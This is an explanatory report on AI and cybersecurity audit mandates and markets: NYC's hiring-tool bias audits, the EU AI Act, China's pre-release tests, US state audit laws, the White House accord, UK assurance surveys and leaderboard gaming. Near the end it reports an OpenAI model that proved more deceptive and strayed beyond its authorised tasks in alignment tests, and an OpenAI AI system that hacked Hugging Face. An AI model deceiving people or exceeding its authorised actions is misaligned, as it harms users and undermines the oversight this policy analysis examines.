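Since the end of 2017, American defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements from NIST. For years the defence department mostly accepted their own claims that they complied. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme will require many of them to prove compliance to an outside assessor every three years.

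The department published the first version of the programme in January 2020, replaced it with a simpler one in 2021, and began putting the requirements into contracts only in November 2025. The first phase relied mainly on self-assessment. The rules set 10 November 2026 as the start of the second phase, when new contracts involving this kind of information will generally require outside certification.

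The department estimated in its 2024 rule that 76,598 companies would eventually need an outside certificate. In late 2025, a year before the second phase, fewer than 100 assessment firms were authorised. 100 firms sharing the work equally would each have to complete about 255 assessments a year, or roughly one every working day. With 200 firms, each would still need to complete 128. An assessment, including preparation, usually takes a team weeks, so the firms would have to be large or there would have to be many more of them.

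Demand will grow gradually because the requirement applies as the department awards new contracts, with full implementation in November 2028. A contractor that can't find an assessor could still lose a contract to a competitor. The department estimated that an outside assessment would cost a small company about $105,000, including the company's own preparation and later annual declarations but not the security measures themselves.

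The assessment industry was slow to grow even though the department had given years of notice. The first firms received authorisation in 2021 but waited more than four years for contracts that required their services. They also had to pass the department's own security assessment. Few firms will hire and train staff for customers who may not arrive for years, especially when the government has already rewritten the programme once.

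### Why some testing markets grew faster

The length of notice before a mandate explains little about testing capacity afterward. Laboratories could test toys for lead paint within months, but European certifiers and American cybersecurity assessors were still scarce after years of notice. Notice helps only if assessors can gain approval during that time. In Europe, a certifier that applied on the day the regulation passed and waited the average time would have been approved less than four months before the rules were first due to apply.

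Who approved the assessors affected how quickly testing capacity grew. The toy programme grew quickly because existing accreditation bodies did most of the checking. The EU couldn't rely as much on existing approvals because it had concluded that some of the old certifiers were unreliable. OSHA's temporary recognition of incumbents is a possible compromise, though in Europe it would have kept the weaker certifiers operating longer.

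A fixed deadline encourages firms to invest, but enforcing one that cannot be met removes useful products from sale. The EU's intermediate deadline in 2024 worked better than its final ones, in that manufacturers did apply. The EU might have spread the work more evenly by also setting dates for submitting complete files, starting with the riskiest products.

An existing test method helped most where the test was a measurement. Two competent laboratories should find nearly the same amount of lead in a sample of paint. By contrast, a certifier reviewing the clinical evidence for an implant must judge whether it is good enough, which takes scarce experts and often several rounds of questions. Cybersecurity assessment is in between, since the 110 requirements are public but an assessor has to decide whether a company meets each one.

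Four cases that differ in many other ways can't separate these influences. In all of them, the assessors could draw on established skills. Assessors under an AI mandate would have less to draw on, especially for the most capable models, where Brundage and colleagues found no full auditing at the end of 2025. Tests for a narrow property, such as how often an assistant leaks private data, could probably spread through existing laboratories fairly quickly. Judging whether a frontier developer's safeguards are adequate would be more like certifying an implant, but without the decades of clinical practice that implant assessors can rely on.

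A government could begin with the few products that pose the greatest risk and add others as assessors gain approval. It could also pay assessors a retainer during the early years, so they don't have to dismiss trained staff if a deadline moves. Europe's device certifiers had no such protection, even though the EU had postponed the deadlines partly because there were too few certifiers.

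## What the first AI audit laws require and how firms have responded

New York City's Local Law 144 has the longest record of any AI audit mandate. It covers software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* says that the tool must have had a bias audit within the past year, the employer must publish information about the audit, and candidates must receive certain notices.

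An independent auditor must calculate the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divide each share by the highest one. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule".

Local Law 144 sets no passing score. An employer whose tool scores 0.5 can publish the result and keep using the tool, if other discrimination laws allow it. The law therefore works more like Los Angeles's restaurant grades than like a minimum safety standard, because it depends on other people reacting to the published results.

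### How employers decided whether the law applied

Few employers had posted audits or notices to candidates when Wright and colleagues (2024) checked in autumn 2023. For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched for the documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

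The missing audits don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law would therefore apply to an employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each, but not to one that uses the same tool and weights all three equally. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets the test, and nobody outside can check their decision.

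Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer with no audit on its website might not use the kind of tool the law covers, consider its tool exempt, be hiding a bad result, or never have heard of the law. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this uncertainty.

Employers also had a financial reason to interpret the law narrowly. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues convert to a theoretical $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit with a low ratio is evidence for the plaintiff. Several auditors told researchers that some clients paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then didn't post the results. One employer took down an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool.

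The student searches covered employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so the results may not represent other kinds of work. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched more broadly in *Auditing the Audits*, with similar results. In more than a year of searching, they found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They cite an industry report that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between the two figures does not measure evasion.

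### What the published audits measured

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports by November 2024. They found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386 measurements, and suspected that employers were posting mainly favourable results.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because each audit compares many groups. If an audit reports 25 ratios and each has an independent 3% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one falls below 0.8 is 53%. Auditors had told researchers that many tools, and perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. The published audits do not clearly show better results than that, so the evidence that employers suppress bad results comes mostly from interviews with auditors.

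A bigger weakness is missing data. In 83% of audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women the tool rejected, it selected 45 of 120 women, and the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.75. If all 20 were women it selected, the ratio rises to 1.08. In general, if a tool selected *s* of the *a* known members of a group and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits wherever they could and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios would be below 0.8. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

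Combining data from different jobs can completely hide a disparity. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women for an engineering job, and 25 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for a nursing job. In each job, the disadvantaged sex advances at half the rate of the other, a ratio of 0.5, but the pooled data show 75 of 200 people of each sex advancing, a ratio of 1.0. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) recommends measuring each position separately and notes that the city's example appears to merge data across jobs and even employers. An employer can therefore post an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring.

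The law allows audits to use test data instead of real applicants' data when there is too little history, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Gerchick and colleagues also describe an auditor that judged whether tools "passed" various standards, and they found no published audit in which it failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients may have chosen not to publish the failures.

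The law created some business for auditors, but not much. Eleven firms produced the 44 reports, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced more than half. Although audits are due every year, the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Part of the work may not need an auditor's time. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their firm, Eticas, built to automate compliance with the law. If software can do most of the work of complying, firms have little reason to train experts.

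### Auditors' access and the city's enforcement

*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed. The law makes employers responsible for the audits, but most employers lease their tools from vendors, and the city has no power over vendors based elsewhere. An auditor may therefore need data from a vendor that is not its client and has no obligation to help.

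According to Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors worried that such loose rules would let bad actors pick favourable data. Strict auditors also risk losing clients, as strict emissions testers in New York did.

The city mostly waited for complaints, although candidates often can't know whether a tool has assessed them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed the first two years of enforcement and judged it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the comptroller's staff rang the city's hotline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The department had found one problem in 32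 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

Those 32 companies came from lists of companies that researchers already knew had published audits, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's review therefore provided no information about employers that had not published audits. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

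DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to start looking for violations that no one had complained about. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak because the law lets employers decide in private that they are exempt, so there would be little evidence of violations even if they were widespread.

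Enforcement may now be changing. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP has gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a data analysis division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More inspectors would help DCWP deal with companies that ignore the law, but many others could still argue that the law does not apply to them.

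Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues point out that researchers can't even describe the trend without knowing which employers use the tools.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU took nearly the opposite approach to hiring tools. Local Law 144 requires an outside audit but no particular result, whereas the AI Act sets requirements the tool must meet and generally lets its developer check that it does.

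The EU AI Act classifies hiring tools as high-risk, along with systems used in areas such as credit, education and policing. The developer must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep records, allow for human oversight, and make the system suitably accurate and secure. It must then write technical documentation, declare that the system conforms to the act, and register it in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the documentation and order a non-compliant system off the market. Customers such as employers have lighter duties, including following the developer's instructions and monitoring how the system performs.

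The act requires outside certification in only a few cases. Developers of some biometric systems need certification from a notified body if they have not fully followed the official standards. Makers of products that already required a notified body also need one. These products include many medical devices, for which a long shortage of certifiers ended only recently. For most other high-risk systems, the act creates work for consultants and in-house compliance staff but does not guarantee customers for independent assessors.

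Developers also have some discretion over whether the act applies. A system in a listed area can be exempt from the high-risk category if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. But the act as passed requires the developer to document that judgement and register the system, and systems that profile people don't qualify for the exemption. A regulator could therefore find and challenge a doubtful exemption, which is very difficult under New York's law.

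The high-risk rules have no track record yet because the EU has delayed them. The act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement, partly because the technical standards were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Like the device makers that complied on time, firms that prepared for the original date have paid early to meet a requirement that their competitors can put off.

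Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied to new models since August 2025. Their developers must give technical documentation to regulators on request and to companies that build on the model. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of any general-purpose model up to 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

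A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. A signatory to its safety chapter writes its own framework for deciding which risks are acceptable and sends the AI Office a report on each model explaining why releasing it is justified. The signatory must normally also bring in independent outside evaluators. The two main exceptions are for a model similar to one already shown to be safe and for a developer that has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

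Under the second exception, a shortage of evaluators can't keep a model off the market. But the exception also lowers demand for evaluators when few are available, and a developer that would prefer no outside evaluation has little reason to search hard for an evaluator.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the act. A company that refuses the code must still comply with the act and show its compliance in some other way.

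### China's tests before release

Since August 2023, China has required companies to carry out a security assessment of any public generative AI service, such as a chatbot, that could influence public opinion, and to file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The filing works much like a licence, because regulators can test the service themselves and send the application back.

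A technical standard from 2024 sets unusually exact pass marks. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It draws at least 1,000 of them to test its model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and at most 5% of the second. Without the 5% limit, a company could pass by making its model refuse almost everything.

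These are outcome rules, but "safe" mostly refers to what the model writes, including whether it contradicts official political positions. A model could pass and still leak private data or help a hacker in ways the questions don't cover. The company also compiles its own questions, so it can train the model on similar ones. The regulators' own tests are the main protection against this.

Companies can do the assessment themselves or hire an outside body. Consultancies advertise help with question banks, test reports and the filing. Many of them sell help with getting an application accepted rather than an independent opinion on whether the model is safe. By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration had accepted 346 services. The requirement clearly did not limit the market to a few giant companies, but the count leaves out companies that gave up or never applied.

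### New audit laws in American states

Several American states passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, but only Illinois has required leading developers to be audited. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the law's main requirements. A frontier developer must publish a framework, updated every year, that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its systems and governs itself. It must also issue a report before releasing a new or modified frontier model. An independent third party must audit the developer every year, under rules that cover auditors' access and how the results are kept and published. The Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group that contributed to the bill's wording, so its article is more reliable on what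 the law contains than on how well it is likely to work.

This design avoids some of New York's problems. The duty falls on the company that builds the model and holds the records, so the auditor doesn't have to get data from a separate company. It would also be hard for a frontier developer to avoid the duty by privately deciding that it doesn't build AI models.

The developer writes the framework, so if the auditor mainly checks that the developer has followed it, a vague framework will make the audit easy to pass. It is also not obvious what a good audit of catastrophic risk would involve. New York's auditors struggled with a simpler task, which was mainly to divide one percentage by another. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to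 measure.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs), for which a state agency will convene working groups to develop standards and procedures. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, sets rules on independence and integrity, and bars anyone not on the register from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Neither law requires developers to buy an audit, as StateScoop and the Transparency Coalition describe them. Another California law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026, but it does not require an outside audit.

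The states' laws may still affect one another. Several frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so an auditor hired to satisfy Illinois might have to register in California first. If registration is quick, it will screen out some unqualified firms without delaying audits much. If it takes as long as designation took for Europe's device certifiers, developers could be required to have an audit when very few firms are allowed to do one.

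Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state might license IVOs, and the Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider a bill in early 2027. Connecticut has chosen a pilot.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force since July 2023 | Employers need yearly bias audits of hiring tools |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Frontier developers need yearly outside audits |
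| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | AI auditors must register |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | State develops standards for IVOs |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in 2026 | State studies licensing of IVOs |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | None unless it passes |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge, September 2026 | Companies promise outside audits |

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but the government did not publish it. On 9 September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies wrote to the president asking for the framework's release. As long as it is secret, buyers can't tell what a favourable review means, so careful developers can't benefit from one as they might from a public certificate.

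On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed a public accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor check whether the controls work, and have a board committee evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord adds that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as optimism and self-policing.

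Meta signed the accord after refusing to sign the EU's code. The code specifies what a company's safety reports must contain and requires the company to send them to a regulator that can fine it. The accord has no such regulator, and its reports go to the company's own directors. These lighter demands probably made the accord easier to sign, though Meta's political interests in Washington and Brussels also differ.

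The accord also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may provide them. Still, the accord does let a developer choose its auditor and narrow the audit's scope while keeping its promise, which encourages developers to shop for a lenient assessor.

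Rugaber and colleagues point out that some signatories had already taken or promised some of these steps. If all six companies report next year that they have internal controls and a board committee, the accord will look like a success even if it changed nothing.

### Why developers support audit laws

OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported laws that require outside audits. The charitable explanation is that they think the risks are serious and that a company would fall behind if it alone were careful. At the White House, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the technology "has very real risks". In the race models, a developer that wants to be cautious gains from a rule that also slows its rivals, so it can sincerely support the rule and still profit from it.

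The scope of these laws is some evidence against a less charitable explanation, that firms want to raise rivals' costs. Illinois's audit requirement applies to major frontier developers, and most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that doesn't have to pay for an audit is not at a disadvantage. The laws could still hurt a large competitor that has spent less on safety, but they are meant to make such a company spend more.

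The companies could have other selfish reasons. They might hope that a mild law will prevent a harsher one, or that a clean audit will help them in court. Public anxiety about AI is also bad for business. The accord came amid bipartisan opposition to data centres, and on the day it was signed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television that he wanted safety claims strong enough that people "don't have a bunch of anxiety".

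A developer gives up almost nothing by declaring its support publicly, so that support doesn't show which motive matters more. A developer would reveal more by supporting a provision that burdened it, such as a requirement to use an auditor it did not choose or to meet a pass mark its current model might miss.

### Why a mandate can't take credit for all safety spending

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the decision followed internal safety tests. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2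 Astra, in November.

Regulation may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to hold the model back. Illinois had signed its audit law two months earlier, the Commission's power to fine developers had begun in August, and the White House accord came the following day. But OpenAI had plenty of other reasons. Business customers don't want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after one of its AI systems hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a second incident would have been much more damaging.

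The law may have played some part. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published safety framework, which gives internal standards more force than they had as mere promises. The rule also gives developers a reason to promise less. Customers, reputation and the law all favoured the same decision, so the decision alone can't show how much each contributed.

The same difficulty affects figures on spending. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on safety in the year before an audit law and $130 million in the year after. If worried customers and the fear of lawsuits would have raised its spending to $125 million anyway, the law added $5 million, not $30 million. The studies of child care and medical devices could estimate what would have happened anyway. That is hard to do here because the Illinois and EU rules cover nearly all the leading developers, and the small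 ones they leave out are too different for a good comparison.

Comparing safety spending before and after an audit law takes effect can also understate the law's effect. Developers that expected the law may have hired safety staff a year or two early, which would have raised their spending before it took effect. A law can also matter without raising spending. If a developer already spends more than the law requires, the requirement starts to constrain it only when a rival catches up and the developer is tempted to spend less on safety.

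One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools widely but chose not to use them for jobs in New York City, in order to comply with Local Law 144. Because the employer behaved differently where the law applied, the law almost certainly caused that decision. But the law did not make the tools any fairer, and the employer still used them on candidates in other cities.

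## Surveys and counts of the AI evaluation market

The best-known figures on the size of the AI evaluation market come from Britain, which had no law requiring AI audits at the time. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimates that 524 firms supplied "AI assurance" there, employing about 12,600 people and generating £1.01 billion of gross value added (roughly, a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms). A market can therefore exist without a mandate, but it is less clear that much of this one is independent testing.

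### What the British figures count

The consultancy Frontier Economics made the estimate for DSIT and sorted the firms into four types:

| Type of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms that also sell AI assurance | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| Companies that adopt AI and assure it in-house | 33 |

Only the 84 specialised companies, about one in six firms, have AI assurance as part of their core business, and some of them may sell other things too. They generate about £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion total. Diversified firms and in-house adopters make up 41% of the firms but only 4% of the workforce. That is about 500 people across 215 firms, or two or three per firm, so AI assurance is probably a sideline for most of them.

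AI developers are the largest group. DSIT thinks this may be because they can see how their models work, which outsiders often can't. Much of the firms' business is consulting, training and help with procedures, and the rest is software for testing AI systems. Britain had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance at the time. The count leaves out charities, universities and research organisations, so it would miss a non-profit such as METR.

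The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market. It also reports 161 UK-based assurance firms, so most of the 524 are apparently foreign firms that sell in Britain. The number of independent assessors also depends on the definition. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) classifies an auditor that has a contract with the company it audits as a second party, not a third, so few commercial auditors would count as third parties.

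### What the forecasts assume

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* projects £6.53 billion of value added by 2035 if the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years. The government's 2025 roadmap raised the figure to £18.8 billion if Britain removes barriers to widespread AI adoption, but it gives no calculation. A year earlier, the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, had forecast more than £18 billion a year by 2030.

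| Forecast | Size | Year | Growth needed each year from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Economics | £6.53 billion | 2035 | 18% |
| UK government | £18.8 billion | 2035 | 30% |
| Social Market Foundation | £18 billion | 2030 | 62% |

The last row may measure something other than value added, so its growth rate is only a rough guide. None of the three is explicitly conditional on an audit mandate. The government seems to have based its figure on the idea that companies that use more AI will buy more assurance, which is why DSIT calls assurance a "derivative product".

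Past growth is uncertain too. A government study in 2023 found 17 specialised companies, and DSIT treats the rise to 84 as evidence of rapid growth. That would mean the number more than doubled each year, whereas Frontier Economics' projection implies past growth of about 18% a year in value. The number of firms and their value can grow at different rates, but the two studies may also have defined the market differently.

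### What buyers and sellers say holds back demand

Many potential buyers of AI assurance are unfamiliar with some types of it. In DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, 98% were familiar with risk assessments, but only 61% with conformity assessments and 35% with red teaming. 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK rules. Companies that bought assurance mostly wanted to protect their reputation.

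Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together AI companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* attributes demand to regulation, liability or market expectations. In March 2026 it ran a workshop in Glasgow with the UK's National Physical Laboratory. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reports that 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps, and gives four reasons for it: unclear regulatory expectations, little awareness of what outside assessors offer, fear of exposing proprietary systems, and limited knowledge of the risks.

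When the organisers asked which policies were most promising, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41%, about four fewer people, chose transparency measures such as registers of AI uses and incident reports. Insurance and legal protection for assured systems were less popular. Most respondents did not choose legislation, even though the attendees work on assurance and standards and many of them would gain from a law that made others buy their services.

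In mid-2025, before the American audit laws, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in or study the field. They overwhelmingly said that regulation and market forces would turn the field into a profession. Two thought developers had too little incentive to buy assurance without regulation and liability. One wanted annual audits to become mandatory in 2027, partly because a company that expects a yearly check will comply in advance. But most interviewees doubted that they could rely on governments to regulate enough, given the political turn toward deregulation.

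Two interviewees said business was best in industries that already have strict rules, such as banking and health care. This suggests that general rules about risk can create demand for AI assessments without an AI audit law, because a bank that must control its risks has a reason to check a model before using it.

Organisations can also meet a requirement with in-house work rather than create a market for it. For *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) conducted 15 interviews in a sector where mistakes can cost lives and policies call for assurance. One intelligence organisation built its own assurance team because the outside market was very new when it started, and it still uses outside tools only for specialised tasks. The police, who had less expertise, paid the National Physical Laboratory to test live facial recognition for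 accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company. Secrecy makes it hard for such buyers to explain what they need, so police forces tend to return to the same few suppliers.

A mandate could clarify expectations and make companies learn about assurance quickly, but it would not remove their fear of sharing secrets. New York's auditors struggled to get data even though the audits were compulsory. A mandate also can't quickly produce skilled staff. British assurance firms told the government that they have trouble finding people who understand machine learning, law and governance, and they mostly train auditors themselves. Certificates for individual auditors may not help clients much. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees said it is hard to know which existing certificates show real ability and which "just look nice".

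### Certificates that customers ask for

Some companies pay for AI assessments that no law requires. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that combines standards with insurance, created AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) describes the standard as covering data protection, limits on what an agent may do, resistance to attack, and error prevention. Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to accounting firms, got its certificate from the assessor Schellman in May. The article presents the certificate as proof that Fieldguide's agents meet the requirements of customers' security, legal and procurement teams.

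AIUC-1 is following the path SOC 2 took earlier. In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant assesses a company's controls over its information systems against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). No general law requires software companies to have one, but large customers often ask for one before they buy. In October 2026 the AICPA opened a consultation on changes to the criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

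The same month, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines an accountant's examination of the company's controls with AIUC-1's technical tests of the agent itself. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai, whose firm Schellman certifies companies against AIUC-1, points out that AIUC-1 includes retests every quarter. New York City's law requires a bias audit only once a year, so a voluntary certificate can require more frequent testing than a mandate.

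The retests are useful only to customers who ask to see them, because the certificate reflects the annual audit. A company can satisfy some of the standard's controls on safety and harm to society with documents alone. As with SOC 2, the company being assessed chooses and pays the assessor.

The bigger limit is that customers pay to avoid their own losses, so a bank has little reason to pay for evidence that the underlying model can't help a stranger make a weapon. AIUC-1 therefore shows that demand for AI assessments can exist without a mandate, but not that harm to outsiders would be widely tested without one.

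Insurers could represent some of those outsiders, because an insurer may have to pay when a customer's AI harms someone else. Armilla, an insurer with an obvious interest in the idea, says in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* that it uses third-party evaluations and certificates when it decides on coverage. Partnership on AI is more cautious. It argues that insurance is not a ready-made way to boost assurance, because insurers first need better assessors whose results they can trust. It also expects insurance to deal mainly with legal liability, which would leave out harms for which nobody can sue.

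Governments can create demand for outside assessors through their own purchasing, without regulating anyone else, but only if they require suppliers to provide outside evidence. DSIT planned to build a tool called AI Management Essentials into government procurement, but the tool is a self-assessment, so a supplier could complete it without hiring anyone.

### Supply and funding after the 2026 laws

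Several American accounting firms entered the market in the second half of 2026. O'Bannon (2026) reported in July that the accounting firm Aprio had gained accreditation to certify organisations against an international AI governance standard. In November, another accounting firm, Sensiba, announced its accreditation as an AIUC-1 assessor (Sensiba, 2026).

The new state laws may not have attracted the assessors, although the timing fits. Aprio must have started its application before Illinois's governor signed the audit law in July, and Fieldguide had its certificate in May. The new accreditations also cover a company's management of AI and the behaviour of business agents, whereas Illinois requires audits of how frontier developers handle catastrophic risks. An accountant who can check whether a company follows its procedures for approving AI tools may not be able to judge whether a model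 could help someone build a biological weapon.

Funding is equally weak evidence that mandates affect the evaluation market. The British government announced its £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund in September 2025, well before the American laws, because it judged that the market offered weak incentives for assurance research.

Even a successful frontier mandate might not create a large industry. If ten developers each had to spend $10–50 million a year on outside assessment, the total would be $100–500 million, less than Britain's AI assurance market generated in 2024. Such a mandate is more likely to support a few expert organisations than hundreds of firms. New York's rule reaches many more companies but has created little business for auditors.

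### Leaderboards and safety trackers

Benchmarking is a separate trade from auditing. An auditor has one client and usually keeps the details private. Leaderboards gain their influence by publishing comparisons of many products, and because the public can usually read them for free, they need another source of funding.

Money for AI evaluation often comes from the developers. The best-known leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its operator, LMArena, became a company in 2025, raised $100 million from investors and began selling evaluation services to AI developers. OpenAI paid the non-profit Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of OpenAI's role only after the company had announced a record score.

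Chatbot Arena shows visitors answers from two anonymous models to the same question and asks which is better. It turns millions of these votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers also used the site to ask anonymous models who had made them, which revealed models that developers were testing privately.

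Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4. Private testing lets a developer enter many versions and reveal only the one that scores best. If 27 versions all have a true score of 1,300, and chance typically moves a measured score by about 10 points, the highest measured score will be about 1,320 on average. To show that such chance differences occur, they entered two identical copies of one model, which received scores of 1,052 and 1,069.

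The voting data also had value, because a developer can train its next model on the questions that visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test that resembles the Arena. They also found that 205 models had quietly stopped appearing in contests, although the operator listed only 47 as retired.

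LMArena disputed much of this. It said that its policy on private testing had been public for about a year, that any developer could test privately, and that developers could not simply pick their best score to publish. A released model keeps collecting new votes, so the effect of a lucky early score should shrink. LMArena also objected that the 112% gain came from a test with an AI judge, not from human votes.

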